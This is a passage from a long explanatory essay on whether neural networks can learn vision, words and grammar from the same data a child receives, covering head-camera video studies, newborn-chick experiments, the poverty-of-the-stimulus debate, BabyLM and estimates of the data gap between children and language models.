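Three other versions of the network trained on the single child's video once, in order of age. This is hard for a neural network because training on an ordered stream can erase what it learned earlier. The team cut the video into ten-second clips and shuffled them within windows of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. They chose the one-day window to loosely imitate what sleep might do with the day's memories. All three versions performed about as well as the one trained on thoroughly shuffled clips. So the network could learn these abilities from scenes in roughly the order the child saw them, though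 every version shuffled clips within windows of at least five minutes.

To find out which part of the design was responsible, Aw and colleagues changed the training task and the readout method separately. In the alternative training task, the network received only 10% of each frame. In the alternative readout, a program searched for patches with similar features without altering the input. These are the scores for the smaller network, trained on BabyView each time.

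| What the network saw in training | How the program got an answer | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame one, 10% of frame two | Altering the input | 0.62 | 94% | 0.50 |
| All of frame one, 10% of frame two | Matching features | 0.53 | 87% | 0.42 |
| 10% of each frame | Altering the input | 0.54 | 72% | 0.48 |
| 10% of each frame | Matching features | 0.34 | 70% | 0.38 |

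The full design scored best on every test. Depth scores depended mainly on the training task, while outline scores depended mainly on the readout and fell very little when 90% of both frames was hidden. The two readouts appear to have used somewhat different sets of depth examples, so small differences in the depth column mean little. In another version, the network received 55% of each frame and its outline score fell to 0.21, so the amount of masking matters as well as how it is divided between the frames.

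Aw and colleagues also compared the networks with brain recordings from people and macaques looking at pictures. Training on children's video instead of the usual data reduced V-JEPA2's match with higher visual areas by 10.4%, and ZWM's by about 2%. But V-JEPA2 had the better match when trained on the usual data, and when trained on children's video it still matched almost as well as the smaller ZWM. In every network, early layers corresponded to early visual areas and deeper layers to later ones. The resemblance to the brain is therefore weak evidence that ZWM in particular learns as a child does.

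### How much did people build in?

ZWM needs no labels, but people wrote the programs that query it. A person had to decide that moving a patch and seeing what moves with it is a good way to find an object. A core-knowledge theorist could reasonably say that this program contains much of the concept of an object as a thing whose parts move together.

However, the program cannot find a cup without a network that has learned which patches tend to move together, and the scores for outlines were still rising late in training. Aw and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They suggest that the network's design, learning method and readout programs could be innate, perhaps as evolved circuits, while everything the network represents about particular scenes comes from experience. They see this as a challenge to strong nativism, which holds that infants are born with extensive mental content.

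The evidence supports that position for the abilities they tested, if the readout programs count as machinery. It doesn't support the stronger empiricist claim that general learning is enough, because ZWM did not learn the programs. Aw and colleagues suggest that a future system might. Until one does, the researchers are supplying part of what a child would have to acquire or inherit.

The tests also cover only a narrow part of seeing. ZWM works with two frames, so it has no memory of anything that went out of sight before them. Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported in 1985 that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box stood, as if they remembered the box. ZWM cannot attempt a test like this. Aw and colleagues left such tests out because a model might fail them through poor memory rather than a poor grasp of physics.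 That is a fair reason, but it leaves object permanence untested, and object permanence is one of the central examples in the case for core knowledge.

ZWM also makes a single prediction even when several outcomes are possible. If a ball might roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error is a blur of both. This makes it hard to predict far ahead, since uncertainty grows with every step.

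ZWM also does not address named categories. It can outline a cup without treating cups as a kind of thing. Orhan and Lake mostly measured how well networks recognize categories, and networks trained on children's video did much worse at this than networks trained on curated photographs. ZWM did well on motion, depth, outlines and simple physics, so it closes much of the gap for those abilities, but it does not narrow the gap in recognizing categories.

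Comparisons with children are mostly missing too. Aw and colleagues assumed that people would do nearly perfectly on these everyday tasks and used specialised computer systems as a substitute for testing them. They did record the order in which ZWM's abilities emerged. It had made most of its improvement on depth by 5% of training, on physics by 9%, on motion by 17% and on outlines only by about 70%. It would be interesting if infants followed the same order, but the team says the order partly reflects how difficult each test was. A fair comparison would require giving infants and machines matched tests at matched amounts of experience.

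### Raising chicks and networks on the same sights

Nobody can record everything a child has seen, let alone control it. Justin Wood and his colleagues avoid this problem by working with newborn chicks. The chicks hatch in darkness and grow up in a chamber where screens show a single virtual object, so the experimenters know nearly everything the chicks have seen. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see. After some days, the experimenters show the familiar object from new angles on one screen and a different object on another, and measure which one the chick stays near. Chicks can recognise the familiar object from the new angles.

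In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a simulated animal around it and trained networks on the images from its viewpoint. The networks could then also distinguish the objects from new angles. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found the same with vision transformers, the flexible type of network that ZWM uses. Like Orhan and colleagues, they used time in place of labels, training the transformers to produce similar outputs for images that came close together in time.

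The chick studies are the most direct evidence against the idea that networks always need far more data than a newborn animal. Comparisons between a toddler and an ImageNet network change the learner, the amount of data and its content all at once. In the chick studies, the animals and the networks have nearly the same surroundings, and the networks' disadvantage largely disappears. This suggests that machines seem inefficient partly because they are compared with animals that had a different kind of experience.

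The match is still imperfect. The networks saw what a simulated animal would have seen, while a real chick decides where to go and what to look at. The experimenters also trained a readout on labelled images to get the networks' answers, whereas the chick just walked to its object. And a network can go over the same images many times, so a network and a chick that see the same number of images may not get the same amount of practice. Telling one object from another in a nearly empty chamber is also much easier than making sense of a kitchen, so a method that matches a chick there might fall behind a child as the scenes become more complicated.

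## Can a machine learn words and grammar from what a child hears and sees?

Learning to outline a cup does not teach a network that English speakers call it "cup". To learn the word, a child has to connect a sound with something in view, and there is nearly always more than one candidate. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this difficulty, known as the problem of reference, famous in 1960 with the story of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" in an unknown language as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the rabbit, its colour or the field.

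Family life makes the problem harder, as *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* explains. Infants hear a continuous run of words, many of which don't name objects. Adults also talk about things that are somewhere else, and often nobody points.

Psychologists disagree about how children learn what words mean. Some think children mostly keep track of which words and things turn up together. A child who hears "ball" with a ball, a rug and a dog in view cannot tell which one it names, but if she hears it again with a ball and a chair in view, she can work out that it names the ball, the only thing present both times. Others think children also need built-in assumptions (for example, that different words have different meanings) or an ability to work out what the speaker has in mind.

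### Sixty-one hours with Sam

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the simplest of these theories could explain. They used 61 hours of transcribed SAYCam video of Sam, recorded when he was between 6 and 25 months old. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours and gave them 600,000 frames paired with 37,500 utterances.

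Their system has two parts. The first is a vision network that had already trained on Sam's video without labels. It turns a frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. The second part stores an embedding for every word and averages those of the words in an utterance to get one for the whole utterance. The system measures how well a frame and an utterance match by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

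Training is contrastive, meaning the program learns by comparing true pairs with false ones. At each step it takes a batch of frames with their utterances and compares every frame with every utterance. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and one utterance is "you want the ball?". Its similarity is 0.3 to its own frame, and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two. A formula turns these similarities into shares that add up to one. With the scaling from the follow-up study by Vong and Lake, its own frame gets 77%, and the others get 18% and 4%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true frame's share. To reduce it, the program adjusts the weights to make the true pair more similar and the false pairs less similar. If the true pair's similarity rises to 0.4, its share rises to 93%. The program also does this in reverse, matching each frame with an utterance.

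Nobody tells the system which word in the utterance matters or which part of the frame it refers to. Words like "you" and "the" occur with every kind of scene, so training moves their embeddings in no consistent direction. "Ball" occurs more often than chance with pictures that contain a ball, so over many batches its embedding moves closer to the embeddings of those pictures.

The test is modeled on one often used with children. The system gets a single word and four frames, one showing the thing the word names and three from other categories picked at random, and it chooses the frame most similar to the word. The researchers used 22 categories that Sam had often both seen and heard about, such as ball, crib, car and kitchen, with 100 trials for each. The system chose correctly in 61.6% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

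When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that each went with the wrong frame, the score fell to 26.7%. The shuffled version had the same frames and words, so the system must have learned from which words and sights occurred together. A version with an untrained vision network scored 38.0%, so most of the success also depended on what the network had learned from the video beforehand.

CLIP, a network OpenAI trained in the same contrastive way on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, got 66.7%, only about five points more than Sam's network. The small gap makes Sam's network look better than it is. Some frames are hard to name, since a picture labelled "hand" or "floor" usually shows plenty of other things. A readout trained on thousands of labelled frames got 81.6%, so the pictures contained useful information that CLIP missed.

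Even with 1% of the labelled frames, the readout scored 65.9%. Vong and colleagues conservatively estimate that one labelled example is worth at least seven examples of a word in natural speech, but they found that ten to a hundred natural pairings were enough for many words.

They then tried 64 words with pictures of single objects on a white background, like those psychologists show to infants. The score dropped to 34.7%, while CLIP got 99.4%. The network was right more than half the time for 16 of the words, and did better than chance on another 42. For three of the four words whose test pictures they published, it got the hardest picture wrong every time. A little of what it had learned carried over to unfamiliar objects.

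Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that this was the first time anyone had trained an AI model to learn words "through the eyes and ears of a single child", although the model received a written transcript instead of sound. The experiment shows that tracking which words and images occur together can get word learning started, with no built-in assumptions about what words mean. Children may still use such assumptions, or their understanding of other people, to learn faster or to learn words that this method misses.

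### Two more children

A result from one child could depend partly on that child's home. People had transcribed only part of Sam's video, so *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* used speech recognition software to transcribe video from all three SAYCam children. This produced 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as before.

The software sometimes invented repeated phrases, which the researchers filtered out. It was also so poor at telling speakers apart that they kept everyone's speech, including the child's. They also replaced the vision network with a newer type. On the videos from the original study, the new system scored 56.9% on the 22 categories, compared with 61.6% for the old one. Timing errors of a few seconds may not matter much because a child's view often stays similar for that long.

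They also addressed a weakness of the first study, whose test frames came from the same videos as its training frames, though people had selected the test frames separately. A system trained only on Sam's other videos scored 57.1%, so it had not merely memorised particular scenes. Training on all of Sam's video, about three and a half times as much data as in the original study, raised the score only to 63.2%.

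To compare the children, Vong and Lake chose 41 categories that all three had seen and heard about, and tested each child's system on frames from that child's video. The best scores were about 51% for Sam, 49% for Asa and 43% for Alice; guessing would again score 25%. Sam's score may be slightly inflated because some of his test videos overlapped with the training videos. More elaborate language networks, including one that also learned to predict the next word, did no better overall.

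The basic finding held for all three children, but how much the systems learned varied from home to home. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that Alice's score was lower because her recordings often included her parents talking to each other about things out of view.

Some children learn well from speech that isn't meant for them. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) studied infants learning Tseltal, a Mayan language, in a community where adults seldom talk to babies. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings they could only have picked up by overhearing. A Tseltal infant may often see what the adults are talking about, which would make her task easier than that of Alice's network. She can probably also use clues the network lacks, such as where people are looking and what they are about to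 do.

### How closely speech matches the scene

EgoBabyVLM, a benchmark Lin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, is a much harder test of the same idea. It measures how well the speech in a collection matches the pictures, and it tests systems trained on that collection.

To compute the alignment score, Lin and colleagues used an existing version of CLIP to score the similarity of each utterance to the frames that go with it. They then shuffled the utterances and scored the mismatched pairs. The more often speech describes what is in view, the more the true pairs' scores should exceed those of the shuffled pairs. The alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap at all.

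If a coin toss decides whether to draw a true pair or a shuffled one, and you see only the pair's similarity score, the alignment score is how much you learn about the toss, in bits. For BabyView it is 0.012, so even the best possible guesser would be right at most 56% of the time. For a collection of photographs with captions it is 0.916, so the best guesser would be right at least 95% of the time.

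Head-camera video from adults scored 0.017, and instructional videos from the web scored 0.193. With a second scoring network, made for video as well as pictures, BabyView scored 0.059 and the captions scored 0.969. Lin and colleagues tried three more scoring methods, and everyday video scored close to random pairing each time.

A low score does not prove that the speech is unrelated to the scene. All the scoring networks learned from curated data and may fail to recognise a half-hidden cup in a child's view. They also compare words only with what is in view while someone is speaking. If a mother says "where did your shoe go?" and the shoe turns up ten seconds later, the child may well connect the word with the shoe, but the score will not reflect that connection.

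Some of the gap also comes from how Lin and colleagues built the caption collection. The original captions came with too few pictures, so they searched the web for more and kept those that a network rated as excellent matches. The collection is therefore an extreme example of curated data.

### What two kinds of model learned from the same amount of data

Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each collection. One was contrastive, like the model that learned from Sam's video, but it also kept training on pictures alone and text alone so that it would not lose what it had learned about each. The other was generative and learned to produce the words that went with a picture. Each collection had about 1.1 million words, four million images for the vision network, and between 400,000 and 500,000 pairs of images and text. Each model's vision and language networks had trained only on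 that model's collection.

The test has about 3,700 trials. In each noun trial, the model has to pick which of two pictures matches a noun. The wrong picture shows something of the same general kind, such as a cat instead of a dog. Other trials test adjectives (a red mug or a blue mug) and eight kinds of sentence, such as "the dog is chasing the cat" against "the cat is chasing the dog". All the words occur in each of the four collections, some more than 500 times and others only once. An image generator made the pictures, and other AI models discarded those that did not match their captions.

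Guessing would get 50% on every test. The last row is a control in which the captions went with the wrong pictures.

| Training data | Alignment score | Contrastive model, words | Contrastive model, sentences | Generative model, words | Generative model, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (infants) | 0.012 | 53.4% | 53.8% | 51.2% | 49.7% |
| Ego4D (adults) | 0.017 | 50.2% | 51.5% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
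| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 60.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 68.8% | 64.1% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Captions fully shuffled | – | 49.2% | 48.2% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

Both kinds of model learned from captions but learned little from the infants' video. The contrastive model trained on BabyView got 63.5% on counting, for example choosing between two dogs and four, but only 52.0% on nouns. The same model trained on captions got 77.5% on nouns. CLIP, which had a far larger training set, got 78.8% overall, and a large generative model got 93.4%, so it was possible to score well on the test.

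Lin and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how well the words match the pictures. But the collections also differ in how closely they resemble the test pictures, which show one or two things clearly and so look far more like captioned photographs than like pictures from a toddler's helmet. The caption-trained models would therefore have an advantage even if BabyView's speech were perfectly aligned with its video.

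They controlled for this by keeping the same captions and mismatching only some of the pairs. When a quarter, a half and three quarters of the captions were mismatched, the contrastive model's overall score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, 64.6% and 61.2% respectively. It fell to 48.8%, about the level of guessing, only when every caption was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave some of their pictures random labels. The generative model was less robust, scoring 50.9% when three quarters of the captions were wrong.

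The contrastive model still learned quite a lot when only one caption in four was right, which suggests that BabyView is difficult not only because most of its speech is about something other than what is in view. Even when an utterance in BabyView does refer to something in view, it usually refers to a small part of a cluttered picture. The mismatches are also probably systematic, unlike those in the shuffled captions.

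### Why both results can be true

Vong and colleagues seemed to show that a network can learn words from a child's video, and Lin and colleagues that it can't, because they tested for different things. The network trained on Sam's video had to choose between frames from Sam's own camera. When it had to recognise unfamiliar objects on a white background, its accuracy was 34.7%, much closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

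Lin and colleagues also ran Vong and colleagues' network on DevBench, an earlier set of tests adapted from studies of children. It scored 59.2% on a test with two pictures and 27.7% on one with four, where guessing would score 50% and 25%. The model Lin and colleagues had trained on BabyView scored 57.0% and 30.0%. The two systems are about equally weak when the pictures come from outside the child's world, though DevBench is small (the two-picture test has 75 trials), so differences of a few points mean little.

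The choice of wrong answers also affects how hard a test is. In Sam's test they came from random categories, so the network might have to tell a car from a crib, which it could often do from the room or the lighting. Lin and colleagues' test required closer distinctions, such as telling a fork from a spoon. Their test also covers rare words, while Sam's covers only common ones. But rare words cannot be the main explanation, because the caption-trained models' advantage was largest for common nouns.

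Another difference is that Sam's network learned from one home. "Cup" only had to cover the few cups in that home, whereas BabyView mixes the cups and kitchens of 31 families. Each BabyView child's recordings may contain enough to learn that child's own words, and pooling the recordings may make those words harder to learn. Someone could test this by training on one BabyView child at a time and testing on that child's own frames, as Vong and Lake did with SAYCam.

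The careful transcripts of Sam's video probably helped only slightly, since using automatic ones lowered the follow-up study's score by about five points. Lin and colleagues cleaned their automatic transcripts by removing the child's own speech and any utterances the software was unsure about.

The experiments indicate that a generic network can learn which things go with which common words in a child's surroundings, but that present methods do not turn this into word knowledge that works reliably elsewhere. Infants can apply at least some words more widely, since they understand them when tested with pictures of objects they have never seen. No one has yet given children and these networks exactly the same test after the same amount of experience.

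Lin and colleagues think the remedy is better learning methods, and they have set up a public competition whose entrants may train models only on BabyView. They suggest that models should track things over time, use where people look and point, and connect words with actions. They used small networks and single frames, so their results do not rule out that a larger model, or one that takes in video, would do better with the same recordings.

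*Objects Before Words* (2026) tried one version of this. Its system, BabyMind, divides each frame into candidate objects and tracks them through a short stretch of video around the utterance. It then matches the utterance with the whole group of objects, so the named thing only has to be one of them and can appear slightly before or after its name. On a version of Sam's test with 15 non-overlapping categories, BabyMind's accuracy was 2.6 points higher than that of Vong and colleagues' method. One might have expected a larger gain if the network's main problem were difficulty picking out objects.

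### The poverty of the stimulus

Children also have to learn how words combine, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that experience could not be enough to teach them this. His best-known example concerns English questions. A child who hears "the dog is hungry" and "is the dog hungry?" might conclude that you make a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences.

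The two rules give different results for "the dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" gives "is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker would say. To form the correct question, "is the dog that is barking hungry?", the child has to treat "the dog that is barking" as a unit. Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right, yet children do not seem to try the wrong one. Parents don't often correct their children's grammar, so correction can't explain this.

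This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Its proponents conclude that children must already expect grammatical rules to apply to phrases rather than to positions in a string of words. Chomsky considered this expectation part of universal grammar, inborn knowledge of what human languages can be like. Every learner needs some inductive bias, so the two sides disagree about whether children need one specific to language.

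Critics reply that children's input is richer than the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument claims. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* argues that children get tens of millions of words of language by the age of five. But more speech helps only if it includes sentences that distinguish between the possible rules. The paper also argues that children need more than exposure, citing hearing children of deaf parents, for whom exposure to speech was not enough. Those cases are evidence that conversation matters, which is compatible with either view of what is inborn.

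### Grammar from a million words of family talk

A language model can test part of Chomsky's argument because it has no built-in English grammar or expectation about phrases. Lin and colleagues trained a small version of BERT, a network that learns by filling in hidden words, on 1.12 million words of transcribed speech from BabyView. They tested it with Zorro, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains an error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It passed 76% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

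The same kind of network trained on the same number of words from photograph captions got only 62%. Captions are better for learning what words refer to, but everyday speech was better for learning grammar. One likely reason is that captions nearly all have the same form ("a man riding a horse"), while people at home ask questions, give orders and say what they want. A machine might therefore learn grammar less well if developers chose its training text only for how well it describes pictures.

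The type of model also mattered. GPT-2, which predicts the next word, scored only 60% on Zorro after training on the same family speech, so a lack of evidence in the speech does not explain its low score.

Training BERT to also match sentences with BabyView frames did not improve its Zorro score, which was 75% afterwards. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the transcripts of Sam's video and found that adding the frames made the next word slightly easier to predict but did not fundamentally change what the networks learned about language. The networks trained on text alone had already learned to separate nouns from verbs, along with some rules of agreement. Sight may still help with learning grammar, but present methods may be unable to use it when speech and scene match this loosely.

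Zorro covers thirteen kinds of grammatical pattern, and a model can get some of them right by learning which words tend to appear next to each other. Chomsky's example was meant to rule out that kind of shortcut. Aditya Yedetore, Tal Linzen and their colleagues tested his example directly in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), training two types of network on transcripts of adults talking to children. The networks became good at predicting this kind of speech, but the questions they formed fitted the incorrect word-order rule better than the correct rule.

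That result supports the argument's proponents on one point, that a learner can take in a lot of child-directed speech and still settle on the wrong rule. It does not show that the networks failed because they lacked inborn grammar. A child who hears "is the dog that is barking hungry?" can usually see the dog and knows which part of the sentence is the question, while these networks had only the words.

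### Ten million words, or a hundred million

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, has tested the same thing on a larger scale since 2023. Entrants try to train the best language model on either 10 million or 100 million words, amounts the organisers chose to be within the range of what a child might hear while growing up. Entrants choose the network's design and how to train it. The organisers then test the models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and on tasks that need some understanding of a text's meaning.

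The winners of the first round used LTG-BERT, an improved version of BERT. The organisers reported that these models did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. But this result applies to a fixed set of tests that reward grammar heavily, and a BabyLM model would be of little use for answering questions about history. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by giving the model simple text first and harder text later, but this mostly made little difference.

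In 2024 the best method combined filling in hidden words, as BERT does, with predicting the next word, as GPT models do. One track let models learn from pictures as well as text, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. The 2025 competition added a track for models that learn by interacting with a teacher, which brings the contest a little closer to children's conversations.

These results weaken a strong version of the poverty argument. A network with no built-in grammar can learn many of the patterns of English without an absurdly large amount of text, so the text contains enough evidence for at least those patterns. The results are much weaker evidence about how children learn them. The BabyLM text mixes transcribed conversation with books, film subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles, so it differs from what a child hears. Models can also train on the same text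 many times, while a child hears a year of family conversation only once. Lin and colleagues allowed their BERT up to 300 passes through its million words.

A model trained on text also doesn't have to find words in a stream of sound, where different people say the same word differently, often over background noise such as a running tap. Text also leaves out tone of voice, which can help to mark where a phrase ends, and the situation that gives people a reason to speak. A model can learn from family transcripts that "the banana is yellow" is more likely than "the television is yellow" without being able to recognise a banana. Parents seldom tell a child that a banana is yellow while she is holding one, and in Lin and colleagues' test of such facts about colour, shape, size and material, the BERT trained on BabyView speech got 64%, compared with 74% for the one trained on captions.

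## How much less data does a child need, and does evolution count as data?

Even BabyLM's larger limit of 100 million words is tiny compared with the tens of trillions of tokens that developers use to train leading language models. Some people conclude that children must learn in a fundamentally better way. Others answer that a word count leaves out most of what helps a child learn, such as what it has seen and what it inherited.

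### Counting words

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower limits for how much language people take in. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child who hears little speech gets about a tenth of that. By age twenty, someone who has heard little speech and does not read has taken in about 30 million words, and someone who has read two or three books a week for years has taken in perhaps 400 million.

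In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reached a figure between these limits. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million by adulthood. Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but the difference is too small to matter here.

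| Person | Words so far | How many times more Llama 4 Scout had |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 6.7 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 670,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who heard little speech and does not read | 30 million | 1.3 million |
| Adult, at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 200,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 100,000 |

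In the summary of a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank put the gap at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000, and sometimes a million. The children who hear the least language are important evidence because, as Frank points out, they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

These ratios compare the amount of data people get with the amount developers use, which may be far more than a model needs for any one ability. Developers use trillions of tokens because the text is available and more of it makes models better, and the resulting models know more facts than any person does. A fairer test would measure how many words a model needs to match a particular human ability.

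How much less data a child needs depends on the ability. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a critical essay hosted by Wellesley College, argues that the approach behind large language models cannot learn language from only millions of tokens. That claim is too strong for grammar, since Lin and colleagues' BERT learned a good deal of it from 1.12 million words of family talk. The claim is more plausible for reasoning about unfamiliar tasks. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of language could at best produce incoherent continuations of a text. He also warned that researchers usually give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help, so part of the apparent gap may come from the tests.

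### Counting bytes

Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, made a well-known calculation of how much data this adds. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reconstructs it from his slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, which gives a total of about 1,150 terabytes. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has received 20 terabytes. By this count, the child has had about 57 times as much data as the model.

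The essay corrects several of these numbers. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the essay adds only 20% for the second eye. With these changes, the four-year-old's total falls to about 86 terabytes. Forty trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 80 terabytes, so the child and the model receive about the same amount of data.

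However, text is partly predictable, so the essay estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of information, although it takes up 16 bits of storage. Measured by information rather than storage, the child is ahead again, by a factor of about four.

Visual input is also highly predictable, because a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. For this reason, the writer Gwern calls the raw rate of sensory data meaningless in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). The guinea-pig figure already allows for some redundancy within the eye's signals, but not for the repetition when a child looks at the same table throughout a meal. In Orhan and Lake's experiments, it took about 27 frames from Sam's camera to match one chosen photograph.

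Gwern suggests that a picture contains the equivalent of a few hundred or a thousand tokens. At 300 tokens per picture, a person who took in one new picture a second for fifteen hours a day would receive about 100 billion tokens by the age of eighteen. That total is within Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses together, and is about 1/400 of Llama 4 Scout's training data. The retinal method, continued to the same age, gives about 27 times as much as that training data, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

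Even a perfect measure of information would not settle the matter, because information can be as useless to a learner as television static.

Blind people provide better evidence. People blind from birth are not far less intelligent than sighted people, as they should be if the volume of visual data explained human intelligence. Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people who rely on signing and reading, who he thinks take in far fewer than 200 million words. His argument is weaker, because sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child of signing parents may take in as much language as a hearing child. The evidence from both groups makes it unlikely that billions of extra pictures explain how children manage with so few words. It doesn't show that people could do without any sensory experience, since a blind child still handles a cup and hears it break.

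### Would a much bigger network need less data?

The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is much larger than current models. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the brain's size explains part of the child's advantage. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, but a scaling law can be used to estimate how much difference size could make.

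A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, along with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited data.

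Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data for 240 of the original runs from a published chart. They found that the 2022 constants fitted these data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, and calculated new ones.

| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

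Suppose developers have split their computing budget between size and data in the best possible way. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so with the same budget, a network with 1% more parameters has to train on about 1% less data. The extra parameters reduce the size term by a%, and the lost data increases the data term by b%. At the best split these changes cancel out, so the size term must equal b/a times the data term.

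If the number of parameters grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1 + b/a times its old value without changing the total loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data, D, can fall by a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). This factor is 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5, with the 2022 constants, and 2.05^2.73, or about 7.1, with the corrected constants.

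Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term in the loss formula is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075. An infinitely large network would have a size term of zero, so its data term could rise to 0.157 and it could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is still more than 900 times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate.

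A brain-sized network would save even less data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* assumes the brain has 150 trillion synapses and one of the largest models has a rumoured 10 trillion parameters, which makes the brain fifteen times larger. With the corrected constants, a network fifteen times larger would need about a quarter as much data.

Patel rounds the result of the infinite-size calculation to a factor of ten and uses it to argue that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". The result depends only on the two exponents, so it is fairly robust. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that miscounting every network's parameters by the same percentage leaves the size exponent almost unchanged.

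The calculation does apply the formula far beyond the evidence for it. An infinite network has zero tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits worst for runs with very few tokens per parameter. Adding the two terms also assumes that a shortage of data harms a large network no more than a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with between 100 and 400 million different tokens and found that the shortage harmed larger networks more. So size is an even poorer substitute for data than the formula implies.

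Another problem is that people have no comparable loss. According to Gwern, even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. A person never reaches Chinchilla's loss, whether after 200 million words or any other number. The formula estimates how much data a network needs to reach a given skill at prediction, but we compare networks with people on abilities such as conversation and planning.

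Finally, the formula describes networks trained in one particular way, mostly with a single pass through the data. It gives good reason to think that making such networks larger would not, alone, close a thousandfold or greater gap, but it does not cover other training methods. Gwern speculates that the brain combines enormous size with unusually large adjustments at each step of learning, but rates the proposal "unlikely".

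### Getting more out of the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to look for methods that need less data, because collecting more text was cheaper. That has begun to change because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. The simplest method is to reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports an earlier finding that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit of repetition falls quickly.

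Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how well a network could learn from 200 million tokens of web text, the same amount as Patel's estimate for a person, with unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters led to overfitting, meaning the network memorised its training text and got worse at predicting new text. The best loss they reached with these settings was 3.75.

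They then greatly increased weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages memorising. The best value for large networks was about thirty times the usual one. The loss now kept falling as they made the networks larger, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large network.

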